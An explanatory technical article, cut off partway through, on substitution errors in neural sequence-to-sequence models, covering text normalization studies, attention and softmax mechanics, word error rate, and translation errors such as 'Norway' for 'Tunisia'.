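# Substitution errors in sequence-to-sequence models: fluent outputs with a related but wrong item

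## What a substitution error is and the models that make it

A substitution error is a fluent output in which a closely related item replaces the right one. The usual example comes from speech synthesis. In *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to turn written text into the words a speaker would say, and found that the networks occasionally turned "3 cm" into "three kilometers". The output is grammatical and names a length, but that length is 100,000 times too large.

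Networks of this kind are called sequence-to-sequence models. They are trained to read an input sequence and produce an output sequence, usually one word or word piece at a time. Machine translation and speech recognition also use them. A translation system makes the same sort of mistake when it writes "Norway" where the source has "Tunisia".

A substitution error has three properties. First, the output is well formed, so someone who sees only the output notices nothing wrong. Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, wrote of their own models' mistakes that "they just happen to be wrong given the input". Second, the wrong item belongs to the same category as the right one, as when a model replaces one unit, currency or month with another. Third, the input determines which items are right, though there may be more than one. Sproat and Jaitly note that "920" can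 come out as "nine hundred twenty" or perhaps "nine twenty", but never as "nine hundred thirty", and that "Oct 4" can be "October fourth" or "October four" but not "November fourth". When the input allows either of two items, as a source sentence often does with near-synonyms, choosing either one is not an error.

### How the models produce an output

The classic sequence-to-sequence model has an encoder and a decoder. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how they work in machine translation. The encoder turns each input token (a word, piece of a word or single character) into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder then writes the output from left to right. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and the output so far.

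Early encoder-decoder models squeezed the whole input into one vector of fixed length, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed that bottleneck with a mechanism now universally known as attention. Their model keeps a separate vector $h_j$ for every input position $j$. Before it writes output word $i$, it computes a score $e_{ij}$ for how well each input position matches the word about to come, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors:

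$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The weights let the decoder use several input words at once. To translate "the" in "the man" into French, for example, a model also has to use "man", because the noun determines whether the article is "le", "la", "les" or "l'". Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, replaced older recurrent networks but kept attention. In an encoder-decoder transformer, the decoder gets information from the input through a layer that does essentially the same computation.

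What reaches the decoder is therefore a blend of vectors. The characters "cm" do not themselves pass through to the output. The decoder uses the blend, together with the words so far, to give every word $w$ in its vocabulary a score $s_w$, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(s_w)}{\sum_v \exp(s_v)}$$

A small change in one score can cause a substitution error, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model has received "3 cm" and produced "three", and now scores "centimeters" at 4, "kilometers" at 3 and "o'clock" at 0, with every other word negligible. The probabilities are then 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the score for "kilometers" rises to 4.5, they become 0.37, 0.62 and 0.01. The most likely output is now "three kilometers", which is as fluent as the correct "three centimeters".

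The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ given the input $x$ is the product of these next-word probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Decoding is the search for an output that makes this product large. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, which can miss the most probable sequence. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, the greedy choice of first word has probability 0.5 and leads to a sequence with probability 0.2, while a first word with probability 0.4 leads to a sequence with probability 0.28. Beam search, the most common method in translation, reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs at each step, generally between five and ten. A better search only finds outputs that are more probable under the model. If the model gives "three kilometers" a higher probability than "three centimeters",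 even a perfect search returns "three kilometers".

Ordinary training also doesn't treat substitution errors differently from other errors. The standard training loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, so it doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other words. If a model gives "centimeters" a probability of 0.72, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.28 goes to "kilometers", "bananas" or the singular "centimeter", even though the difference would matter a great deal to a listener.

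Most large language models now have no separate encoder. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the shift to "decoder-only" models, which treat the input as the start of one sequence and continue it. According to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), encoder-decoders are still useful for structured transformations where a clear separation of input from output matters. Both designs choose each word from a softmax over the vocabulary, conditional on the input and the words so far, and the product formula holds for both. A decoder-only model translating a sentence is doing a sequence-to-sequence task, and it can also make substitution errors.

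### Text normalization

The clearest examples come from text normalization, the step that turns written forms into the words a speaker would say. A speech synthesizer must do this before it can work out pronunciation. Most words need no change. The hard cases are expressions such as "3 lb", "3:30" and "$39.99", which people write one way and say another. Zhang and colleagues, borrowing a term from the speech technologist Paul Taylor, call each type of expression a semiotic class. Dates, times, measures, amounts of money and plain numbers are all semiotic classes, each with its own conventions for reading aloud. *An Expanded Taxonomy of Semiotic Classes for Text Normalization* (Van Esch and Sproat, 2017) added many more, including ratings ("4.5/5", read as "four point five out of five") and eyesight scores ("20/20", read as "twenty twenty").

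The same characters can also be read differently in different contexts. The number in "123 pages" is "one hundred twenty three", but in "123 King Ave" an American speaker says "one twenty three". A system therefore has to identify the possible readings of an expression and then choose the one that suits the context. A system that reads "3 cm" as "three kilometers" makes an error in the first step, because that reading is wrong in every context. One that reads the address as "one hundred twenty three King Avenue" makes an error only in the second step, and a listener can still find the house.

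This makes text normalization an unusually clear-cut task for studying the error. A sentence has many good translations, so people can disagree about whether a given one is wrong, but they don't disagree about how to read "3 cm". The drawback is that natural training data is scarce. People translate documents for others to read, but no English speaker needs "$10 million" spelled out, so researchers have to create the examples themselves. The main public dataset consists of Wikipedia text that Google ran through Kestrel, its largely hand-written normalization system.

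Current speech synthesizers still have trouble with the simple task of reading written expressions aloud. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a test in which the synthesizer of that name read 65.7% of English expressions correctly, the best result among the systems compared. The test includes chemical and physical formulas, serial numbers and e-mail addresses, and it counts misreadings of every kind, so the figure does not show how often substitutions occur.

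### Errors that a listener can and cannot repair

Zhang and colleagues classify a normalization system's mistakes by how they affect the message. If the system turns "the road is 45 km long" into "the road is forty five kilometer long", it has picked the wrong form of a word, and the listener mentally adds the missing ending. If it says "the road is thirty five kilometers long", the listener gets the wrong length. Zhang and colleagues call this second kind of mistake an unrecoverable error. The distinction matters even more in a language like Russian, where number words change their endings with grammatical case, because a wrong ending sounds clumsy but leaves the number correct.

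A listener can correct "forty five kilometer" because English grammar requires a plural noun after "forty five". But if they hear "thirty five" instead of "forty five", grammar doesn't help, because both numbers fit the sentence equally well. Only the written text would reveal the error, and the listener doesn't have it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driver following spoken directions to 197 Pine Ave. who hears "nineteen hundred seven Pine Avenue" and, with no sign of an error in the sentence, goes to the wrong house.

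Listeners sometimes notice a substitution error but still can't tell what the text said. Sproat (2022), in *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, mentions "3 ha" (three hectares) misread as "three inches". Anyone who hears that a farm covers three inches will know that the system has made a mistake, but not whether the text said acres, hectares or square miles. Sproat adds that the rarity of such errors makes matters worse in one respect, because a user can never be sure that the next number is correct.

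Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied this distinction in *A Unified Transformer-Based Framework for Duplex Text Normalization*, where they checked their English system's mistakes by hand. The system made 124 mistakes on 7,551 test cases. They judged 113 acceptable and 11 unrecoverable, or about one unrecoverable error in 700 cases. Not every unrecoverable error is a substitution error. The system read the identifier 10667370 as "one million sixty six thousand seven hundred seventy", which is a substitution because the output is a well-formed number but the wrong one. It also read "Gizmodo.com" as "gi zi z modo dot com". That is unrecoverable by their standard, but it is gibberish rather than a substitution, and a listener can hear that it is wrong. Seven of the 11 unrecoverable errors involved web addresses, and only three involved numbers.

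### Omissions, inventions and word error rate

A model can also omit part of the input, as when one of Sproat and Jaitly's networks read "£5" as "five". This may do as much harm as the false reading "five euros", but a listener who hears only "five" may at least think to ask for the unit. When a model adds material with no basis in the input, researchers usually call it hallucination. A substitution error instead puts a wrong item of the right type in the right place, so it passes a check that the output has a number and a unit wherever the input does.

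Speech recognition has its own, much broader use of the word. The standard measure there, word error rate, lines up the system's transcript with a human one and counts substitutions ($S$), deletions ($D$) and insertions ($I$) against the number of words $N$ in the human transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A substitution in this sense is any place where the two transcripts have different words, and every error counts the same. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "I was at home". The transcripts "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each contain one error in four words, so each scores 25%. The measure also treats all substitutions alike. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of the name Patrick,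 where writing "Patricia" counts the same as writing "playing".

Harrington and colleagues then hand-sorted the substitutions that a variant of OpenAI's Whisper recognizer made on recordings of 13 young British men. Some were harmless, such as "going to" for "gonna". Others were nonsensical, such as "You sport less time" for "You support Leicester". In all, 88.5% of the substitutions did not keep the original meaning, and more than half of those made no sense in context. That leaves roughly 40% of the total that changed the meaning and still read sensibly. This figure is still too high as a count of substitution errors in the sense used here, because it includes cases like "music already" for "music or radio", where the wrong words are of a different type. "Brazil" for "Bradford" does qualify because both are places, although these words are similar in sound, while "centimeters" and "kilometers"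 are similar in use.

### The 2016 challenge

Sproat and Jaitly's paper, subtitled "A Challenge", was the first to treat these mistakes as a problem in their own right. Their networks scored above 99% overall on English text but still made errors, such as reading pounds as euros, that would have ruled them out of any real product. Sproat and Jaitly observed that hand-written systems also make mistakes, but hardly ever of this kind.

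So they announced that they would publish their data, and challenged others to train a system for English and Russian that did better than theirs on the semiotic classes. The system had to use deep learning alone, with no hand-written rules, and the same data, training and test sets, and scoring scripts. They wanted a system that would never read "£" as dollars or euros, or otherwise put a "related but incorrect term" in place of the right one. They had little interest in the overall score, which was already high. They expected people to reply that another type of network would have solved the problem, and answered that anyone could use the data to try it.

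The word "never" makes this standard demanding, because a lower error rate is not enough to meet it. A finite test can show that a system fails but cannot quite show that it will never fail. Sproat repeated the challenge in 2022, asking for unrecoverable errors to be eliminated using neural methods alone. He suggested Russian as a good language to try and said he would be surprised if such methods could not eventually succeed. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, reported that one of the latest models had practically solved number naming, which is one part of the problem.

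## Wrong units, dates and numbers in text normalization

Sproat and Jaitly trained two kinds of neural network on the same text, and these networks made the mistakes behind the 2016 challenge. Both did very well overall but occasionally put a wrong unit, month or number into an otherwise ordinary reading.

### The dataset

Sproat and Jaitly took 1.1 billion words of English and 290 million words of Russian from Wikipedia, split the text into sentences and ran it through Kestrel, which divides each sentence into tokens, assigns each token to a semiotic class and writes out how to say it. A token can be longer than a word, so "Jan. 3, 2016" and "$5 million" are each one token. *Induction of Finite-State Covering Grammars for Text Normalization* (Sproat, 2018) reports that Kestrel's hand-written rules take up 9,840 lines of code for English and 13,278 for Russian. Kestrel uses statistical models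 for a few decisions, such as whether to say a capitalized word as a word or letter by letter.

The result is a long list of tokens, each with a reading beside it. In "A baby giraffe is 6ft tall", the token "6ft" has the reading "six feet", and every other word has a marker that means it should be left unchanged. Most punctuation marks are labeled as silent. According to Sproat, only 7% to 9% of the tokens in Wikipedia need any normalization.

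A network trained on this list learns to imitate Kestrel, including its mistakes, and the scoring counts any difference from Kestrel as an error. Sproat and Jaitly had about 1,000 examples from the test data checked by hand, which suggested that Kestrel was wrong about 0.1% of the time in English and 2.1% in Russian. The most common Russian mistake was to read a year as a counting number ("thousand") where the language requires an ordinal ("thousandth"). In a sample of that size, 0.1% is about one mistake, so the English figure is a rough estimate. Zhang and colleagues later found an error rate of 0.67% for English, using sentences that human annotators had corrected. Each sentence had at least one expression that needed normalizing, which gave Kestrel more chances to go wrong.

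Later researchers found specific errors in the labels. *Transformer-based Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (2022) cites "TIME Magazine", in which Kestrel spells out "t i m e". In *A Chat About Boring Problems*, Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023) found "student stories of 9/11" labelled as "student stories of nine elevenths". They had OpenAI's GPT-4 normalize 7,551 sentences from the dataset. After automatic screening for harmless variation, 540 of its outputs still differed from Kestrel's, but when the researchers checked these by hand, they judged only 108 to be real errors. An accuracy figure on this dataset therefore partly measures agreement with Kestrel, and it does not show how many of the disagreements would mislead a listener.

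### The two designs

The first design divides the task in two. A "channel" network looks at one token, character by character, and proposes possible readings without seeing the rest of the sentence. For "123" these might be "one hundred twenty three", "one two three" and "one twenty three". A separate language model, which has learned which words tend to follow which, then helps to pick the reading that suits the sentence. In outline, for a token $x$ in context $c$, the system looks for the reading $y$ with the highest product of the two probabilities:

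$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p_{\text{channel}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid c)$$

The system discards unlikely proposals from the channel network before combining the rest with the language model. Sproat and Jaitly report that in most cases the channel network gives one word a probability of 0.98 or more. The system then drops all the alternatives at that position, so the language model can't change the choice. In the remaining cases, the system keeps up to five words, each with a probability of at least 0.05. Sproat and Jaitly tried a "shallow" channel network and a "deep" one with more layers, and the deep one was generally better.

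The second design is a single sequence-to-sequence network with attention. Its input is the token, enclosed in markers, with three words of context on each side. Given "I live at 123 King Ave." with "123" marked, it should produce "one twenty three". The input is split into characters, because a network needs the individual digits to read a number, while the output is whole words. Sproat and Jaitly used a short window because a full sentence of characters would have made the input very long.

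Early versions of this network left too many tokens unchanged, because that was correct in the great majority of training examples. Sproat and Jaitly fixed this by keeping only about one in ten of the examples where the correct output was the unchanged token or silence. Training the English network then took five and a half days on eight GPUs.

### Accuracy by class

The table gives the share of test tokens on which each design agreed with Kestrel. The channel network results are for its deep version. The item counts are for the attention network and differ slightly for the channel network.

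| Class | English items | Channel + language model | Attention | Russian items | Channel + language model | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 92,416 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 93,184 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| Dates | 2,808 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 1,495 | 0.892 | 0.976 |
| Counting numbers | 1,067 | 0.944 | 0.989 | 2,387 | 0.804 | 0.940 |
| Measures | 142 | 0.944 | 0.986 | 409 | 0.645 | 0.883 |
| Money | 36 | 0.892 | 0.972 | 19 | 0.474 | 0.842 |
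| Fractions | 13 | 0.562 | 0.923 | 23 | 0.478 | 0.826 |
| Times | 8 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.750 |

The overall scores are less impressive than they look because ordinary words and punctuation make up 93% of the English test tokens. A program that copied every word unchanged and output silence for every punctuation mark would score about 0.93.

Some of the scores for individual classes rest on very few items. An accuracy of 0.750 on times means two errors in eight. Judging from the table, the English attention network made two errors on measures, one on money, two on times and two to four on dates, out of about 280 errors in total. These counts show that such errors happen, but they are far too small to estimate how often they would happen in another text.

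The Russian scores are lower partly because a network can make more kinds of errors in Russian. In most of the number errors that Sproat and Jaitly saw in the channel network's Russian output, the number was correct but in the wrong grammatical case.

### The errors one by one

These are some of the errors that Sproat and Jaitly list, with the Russian ones in translation.

| Written form | Correct reading | Network's reading | Design |
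|---|---|---|---|
| £900 million | nine hundred million pounds | nine hundred million euros | Channel |
| 60 | sixty | six | Channel |
| 2 mA | two milliamperes | two units | Channel |
| 16 GB (Russian) | sixteen gigabytes | sixteen hours | Channel |
| 16 GB (Russian) | sixteen gigabytes | sixteen hertz | Attention |
| 750 volts (Russian) | seven hundred fifty volts | seven hundred fifty hectares | Attention |
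| 70 degrees (Russian) | seventy degrees | seventy grams | Attention |
| 11/10/2008 | the tenth of november two thousand eight | the same, but with "october" for "november" | Attention |
| 2 mA | two milliamperes | two million liters | Attention |
| 1/2 cc | half a c c | one minute c c | Attention |
| 18:00:00Z | eighteen hours exactly, with the zeros and the "z" read out | eighteen hundred cubic minutes | Attention |

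Reading pounds as euros is the clearest example of a substitution in the list. The amount is right, the wrong word is also a currency, and a sentence about £900 million will nearly always make sense with euros instead.

The date error also stays within its category, since October is a month. The network's output for 11/10/2008 was 10 October, which is wrong under both the American convention (10 November) and the British one (11 October). The output uses the 10 for both the day and the month and omits the 11.

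The hertz, hours, hectares and grams that replaced gigabytes, volts and degrees are also units, but they measure different kinds of things. A listener who hears about a "sixteen hertz" memory card or an oven at "seventy grams" will probably notice. Sproat's 2018 talk has examples of both close and loose substitutions. In Russian, a later network read "100 mm" as "one hundred kilometers" and changed a date in May to one in March, and a listener could easily miss either error. In Sinhala, a network read "54 g" as 54 miles and "8 ms" as 8 gigabytes, which would be harder to miss.

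The attention network read "2 mA" as "two million liters", which gets both the quantity and the unit wrong. The "m" might explain "million", since it often means that in amounts of money, but nothing in "mA" suggests liters. The phrase is still well formed, so it counts as a substitution error. It was the only clear case of a wrong unit that Sproat and Jaitly found in the network's English output. The channel network's output for the same token was "two units", which is vague but not false.

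The readings in the last two rows are much further from the text. "Eighteen hundred" is a normal way to begin reading 18:00, but "cubic" and "minute" make an impossible unit together, though each can follow a number. "One minute c c" has the same fault. These readings don't mislead listeners, but they give them no idea what the text said.

### Whether the networks only memorized

In the Wikipedia data, 99.5% of the English test tokens and 98.9% of the Russian ones also occurred in the training data. A network could therefore score very well by memorizing how to read those tokens, without learning anything general about how to read numbers or units. If it did, its errors would be weak evidence of what such networks can learn.

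Sproat and Jaitly tested this by scoring the remaining tokens separately. There were 475 in English and 1,089 in Russian.

| | Tokens in the training data | Tokens not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| English, channel + language model | 99.5% | 82.9% |
| English, attention | 99.8% | 90.6% |
| Russian, channel + language model | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| Russian, attention | 99.4% | 86.7% |

The networks correctly read some complicated new tokens, including "13.1549 km²" in English and "17.04.1750" in Russian. If they had only memorized readings, they would have failed on nearly everything in the right-hand column that needed a new one. The percentages somewhat overstate how well the networks generalize, because they cover tokens of every class, including unfamiliar surnames, which a network gets right by leaving them unchanged.

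By the same figures, around four fifths of the English attention network's errors were on tokens that had appeared in its training data. It got about 180 of roughly 92,000 familiar tokens wrong (0.2%) and about 45 of 475 unseen ones (9.4%). Some of the familiar tokens have different readings in different sentences, and some have faulty labels, so even memorizing the training data perfectly would not have prevented every error.

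### Training on about 11 million tokens

For a language without a system like Kestrel, people would have to write out the readings by hand. One of the authors labelled 1,000 tokens in about seven minutes, and at that speed 10 million tokens would take nearly 1,200 hours, or a few weeks for a small team. Sproat and Jaitly therefore retrained the attention network on 11.4 million English tokens, about 1% of the original amount, and on 11.9 million Russian tokens.

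Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.997 to 0.996 in English and from 0.993 to 0.994 in Russian. Accuracy on measures rose from 0.883 to 0.927 in Russian but fell from 0.986 to 0.958 in English, where errors increased from two to six. The clearest loss was on English dates, where accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.974 and errors increased from a handful to about 70.

Many of these were dates written entirely in digits. The network read 2008-07-28 as "the eighteenth of september seven thousand two", getting the day, month and year all wrong. It read 2009-10-02 as "the ninth of october twenty thousand two". The month is right, but the day seems to come from the end of "2009", and the year from the "20" at the start and the "02" at the end. Both outputs are well-formed English dates.

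The smaller training set may not have caused the drop. Elsewhere in the same paper, Sproat and Jaitly report other English scores for a network trained on the smaller set, before adding a finite-state filter, with an accuracy of 0.997 on dates and 0.972 on measures. They don't explain the difference. Two training runs on the same data may have produced different results, in which case the number of wrong dates depends on chance as well as on the amount of data.

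On unseen tokens, the network scored 95.0% with the smaller English training set and 90.6% with the full one. The smaller set left 3.1% of the test tokens unseen, compared with 0.5% for the full set, and the larger group must include many fairly common tokens that the full set covers. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the network generalized better.

### Later systems on the same data

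The dataset soon became a standard test. In *An RNN Model of Text Normalization*, Sproat and Jaitly (2017) presented it with a recurrent network that still made errors they considered unacceptable for speech. Google ran a public contest with the dataset on the website Kaggle in late 2017. The dataset's page, *text normalization data*, now also links to a Polish version.

Zhang and colleagues built several new networks for the task and trained them on about 10 million English tokens. For the contest, they also made a larger test set from newer Wikipedia text. By then, Kestrel treated phrases such as "5 kilograms" as one token instead of two, a number and an ordinary word. This change reduced their best network's accuracy on English measures from 97.2% to 73.3%. For example, the network read "45 minutes" as "forty five millimeters", although the unit was already written in full and the network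 only had to copy it.

The network made other errors that were just as bad, reading "PKR 60 billion", an amount in Pakistani rupees, as "six hundred billion euros" and 10000 as "one thousand". On the sentences corrected by human annotators, a version that used a grammar to restrict some outputs read the Roman numeral II as "the third" and, in one case, the word "but" as "Sunday". After removing cases where the annotators' label was wrong or the network's reading was an acceptable variant, Zhang and colleagues put this version's error rate at 0.28%, well under half their estimate for Kestrel on the same text. But Kestrel never reads "but" as "Sunday", and its mistakes, such as leaving "ed" unexpanded in "3rd ed", were much less serious than the network's worst errors.

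Models with other architectures made the same kind of error. The memory-augmented network in *Text Normalization using Memory Augmented Neural Networks* (Pramanik and Hussain, 2018) turned Croatian kunas into yen. *Transformer-based Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* compared a recurrent network with one that used BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text, to represent the sentence. For the fraction in "⅞ inch", the recurrent network gave "one dollar" and the BERT version gave "five eighth". Both also read "ideologue" as "homolog", possibly because the training data gave American spellings as the readings of British ones such as "analogue".

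The networks first decide which tokens need normalizing and then work out how to say them. When *Transformer-based Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* supplied the correct decisions for the first step, the share of sentences with an error on this dataset fell from 1.42% to 0.69% for the BERT version. So about half of its faulty sentences, presumably including the one with "ideologue", were due to a wrong decision about whether to change a token. The wrong fraction came from the second step, since the network had correctly identified it as something to normalize.

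### Errors in a network that writes letters

All the networks described so far choose whole words when they normalize a token, so their mistakes are normally still made of real words. Javaloy Bornás and García Mateos (2019), in *A Character-Level Approach to the Text Normalization Problem*, suspected that this was why the errors were so hard to spot, and built a network that writes its output one character at a time. Two encoders read the text in opposite directions using causal convolutions, which compute each position's vector from the characters on only one side of it. The decoder uses attention over the encoders' combined output. The network processes a whole phrase at once, including the words that need no change.

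It got 92.74% of phrases completely right. This is not comparable with the 99% and above that other networks score on single tokens, because one wrong character makes the whole phrase wrong. A closer comparison is Zhang and colleagues' version of the 2016 attention network, which got 97.99% of sentences right, although on different test sentences and with the text already divided into tokens.

Javaloy Bornás and García Mateos then looked through the errors by hand, defined several types and wrote a simple tool to count them:

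| Type | What happens | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop | The network gets stuck and writes until it reaches the length limit | 23,381 | 56.63% |
| Coincidental | A few isolated characters are wrong | 7,159 | 17.34% |
| Early stop | The output ends before the input does | 50 | 0.12% |
| Others | The tool could not classify the error | 10,696 | 25.9% |

These counts are hard to reconcile with the accuracy, which would mean about 14,500 errors in a test set of the stated size, so the shares are only a rough guide.

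Most of the errors are easy to detect. A loop produces a very long output, and an early stop cuts off the end of the phrase. In "Parmentier, Bruno (2000-05-01)", for example, the network stopped after the opening bracket and omitted the date. A typical coincidental error is "fleven thousand ninety one dollars" for $11,091. A spelling check would catch "fleven" because it isn't in any dictionary, and a listener could probably guess the number.

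The unclassified quarter is more troubling. Much of it consists of jumps, where the attention skips or repeats part of the input because two places look alike. Some jumps produce obvious errors, such as "west west highway". But in a sentence about a place with 818 households, the network confused the first 8 with the last one and wrote "eighteen households". The result is fluent but has the wrong number, which is the kind of error the design was meant to avoid.

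Javaloy Bornás and García Mateos argue that such errors are not a real problem for their network. They regard them as ordinary attention failures that happen to look plausible, and suggest that the attention weights could be used to find them. That is reasonable, but they did not build such a detector, and their tool could not count jumps. An error such as "eighteen households" also misleads listeners even if it arose by chance. Their results support a narrower claim, that mistakes are often visible when a network writes letters but rarely when it can only choose whole words.

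### GPT-4 on the same sentences

In the test by Zhang, Bartley and colleagues, GPT-4 had no special training for the task, only a few dozen example sentences in its prompt. They judged nine of its 108 real errors to be unrecoverable, compared with one for Kestrel. GPT-4's count is close to the 11 that Lai and colleagues found for their own system on a test set of the same size, although different people judged the errors.

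In one of the nine errors, GPT-4 read "cd 004913" as "c d four zero four nine one three", replacing the first 0 with a 4, which sounds normal. In another, it read "in 1893 - 94" as "in eighteen ninety three ninety fourths", where a listener would notice the fault and could work out the years. On a first pass, Zhang, Bartley and colleagues counted three errors as egregious, giving an invented extra digit as an example of the label. The one Kestrel error they counted as unrecoverable was "nine elevenths", where GPT-4 correctly gave "nine eleven".

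## Why words with similar uses are confused

A sequence-to-sequence model represents every output word as a vector, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. This helps the model learn from few examples, but it also makes those words easy to confuse.

### How related words get similar vectors

The decoder sums up the input and the words so far in one vector, $h$. Every word $e$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $w_e$ and a single number $b_e$, called its bias. The score that goes into the softmax is

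$$s_e = w_e \cdot h + b_e$$

The dot product $w_e \cdot h$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. The bias is the same in every sentence, so it makes a word more or less likely regardless of context.

During training, the model makes a prediction, compares it with the correct next word and adjusts each word's vector by a small step:

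$$w_e \leftarrow w_e + \eta\,(y_e - p(e))\,h$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $p(e)$ is the probability the model gave the word, and $y_e$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. When "kilograms" is correct, its vector moves toward the current $h$, and when "grams" is correct, its vector moves toward a very similar $h$, because both words follow numbers. Each step also moves the vectors of the wrong units slightly away from $h$, but over many sentences the vectors for units still end up much closer to each other than to those of words that never follow a number.

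The benefit is greatest for words that are rare in the training data. A model that has seen "hectares" only a few times can treat it much like "acres" and so predict fairly well where it belongs in a sentence.

### How context raises the score of every unit

Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary has to read "3 cm" and has already written "three". The next word should be a unit, and this context adds 6 to the score of every unit because their vectors point partly in the same direction. The characters "cm" add another 0.5 to "centimeters". The input adds nothing to "kilometers", but its bias adds 0.9 because the word is more common in the training text. With these invented numbers, "kilometers" scores 6.9 and "centimeters" scores 6.5.

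| Word | From context | From the input | From frequency | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kilometers | 6 | 0 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.60 |
| centimeters | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 0.40 |
| because | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0006 |

The model writes "three kilometers". The context has done its job, since it has practically excluded "because", but it doesn't help with the choice between the two units. The difference between any two scores is

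$$s_a - s_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h + (b_a - b_b)$$

so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out. If they are nearly identical, the first term stays small for any input, and a slight difference in frequency can settle the matter.

Stronger evidence from the input would prevent the error. If "cm" added 3 instead of 0.5, "centimeters" would have a probability of about 0.89. Training pushes the model in this direction, because every example with "cm" moves the two vectors apart along the part of $h$ that depends on the input. A rare word has few such examples, so its vector is more likely to stay close to its neighbors.

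### Norway for Tunisia

In *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*, Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016) reported that their English–Japanese model, a recurrent network with attention, translated "I come from Tunisia" as "I'm from Norway". They argued that representing words as continuous vectors lets a network share what it learns between similar words, such as "dog" and "cat", but also leads it to choose words that fit the context without matching the source.

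The wrong word can differ greatly in meaning from the right one. The network turned a request for an opinion about extramarital affairs into a request for one about soccer. The two topics have little in common except that people have opinions about them. In another sentence, "fragile things" became "valuables", which a traveler might also want to keep in a safe place.

Arthur and colleagues contrasted this with phrase-based translation, the main method before neural networks. A phrase-based system stores pairs of word strings, one in each language, with a probability for each pair. It gets them by matching up words in sentences that people have already translated and counting how often each match occurs. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, shows part of the entry for the German word "europa":

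| English | Probability |
|---|---|
| europe | 0.887 |
| european | 0.054 |
| union | 0.005 |
| it | 0.004 |
| we | 0.002 |

Some of the translations in the list are poor, but each comes from at least one match in the training data. "Asia" could not appear there merely because people use it like "Europe". A phrase-based system can also learn a pair from a single example if it matches the words correctly.

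This contrast explains why phrase-based systems rarely wrote "Norway" for "Tunisia", but they weren't always better with rare words. Arthur and colleagues measured how many of the rare words in the reference translations each system produced, counting a word as rare if it appeared fewer than eight times. On travel phrases, the phrase-based system produced 27% of them and the neural network 17%. On Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, the phrase-based system produced 14% and the neural network 18%. These figures don't show what the systems wrote instead, so the diagnosis rests on examples.

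Sproat and Jaitly gave the same explanation for substitution errors in text normalization, citing Arthur and colleagues. Their networks had learned which expressions can follow a number, and sometimes replaced one with another. Sproat and Jaitly compared this to semantic paraphasia, a speech disorder in which a person says a word related to the intended one, and said that a speech synthesizer should not behave like someone with the disorder.

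Sproat and Jaitly's two-part system offers some support, because it handles evidence from the token and evidence from the sentence separately. The English channel network's proposals included the right reading for 99.8% of tokens, but the full system was right for only 99.3%. So in about 71% of its errors, the right reading was available and the system chose another. Sproat and Jaitly point out that if the channel network proposes both "twenty seconds" and "twenty kilograms", even a wide context from the sentence may not show which is correct.

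### Changing the output layer

If this explanation is right, changing how the model computes its scores should reduce the errors. Nguyen and Chiang tried two such changes in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They started with an Uzbek sentence that mentions the American scientist Anthony Fauci. Their network translated his name as "James Chan", apparently after Margaret Chan, a former head of the World Health Organization. Its top three candidates for the surname were Chan, Fauci and Jenner, all of which appeared in the training data in connection with immunology.

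Nguyen and Chiang rewrote the dot product in terms of the lengths of the two vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$s_e = \|w_e\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta + b_e$$

The cosine measures how well the word fits, regardless of length. For the three names, the parts were:

| | Chan | Fauci | Jenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of word vector | 5.25 | 4.69 | 5.23 |
| Length of $h$ | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
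| Cosine | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.120 |
| Bias | −1.53 | −1.35 | −1.59 |
| Score | 13.2 | 12.8 | 10.7 |

"Fauci" has the highest cosine and the highest bias. "Chan" scores higher only because its vector is longer. If the vector for "Fauci" were also 5.25 long, its score would be about 14.4 and the network would get the name right.

"Chan" was the more frequent name in the training data, and Nguyen and Chiang found that frequent words generally had longer vectors, except for the most frequent words of all. The bias showed the opposite pattern. Frequency helped a word through its bias in the invented example, but through the length of its vector in their networks. Length multiplies the cosine, so it helps a frequent word most in contexts the word already fits, which are the contexts where a related word can be chosen over the right one.

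They first fixed the length of every word vector, and of $h$, at the same value $r$. The score then becomes $r^2\cos\theta + b_e$, so a frequent word can no longer score higher by having a longer vector.

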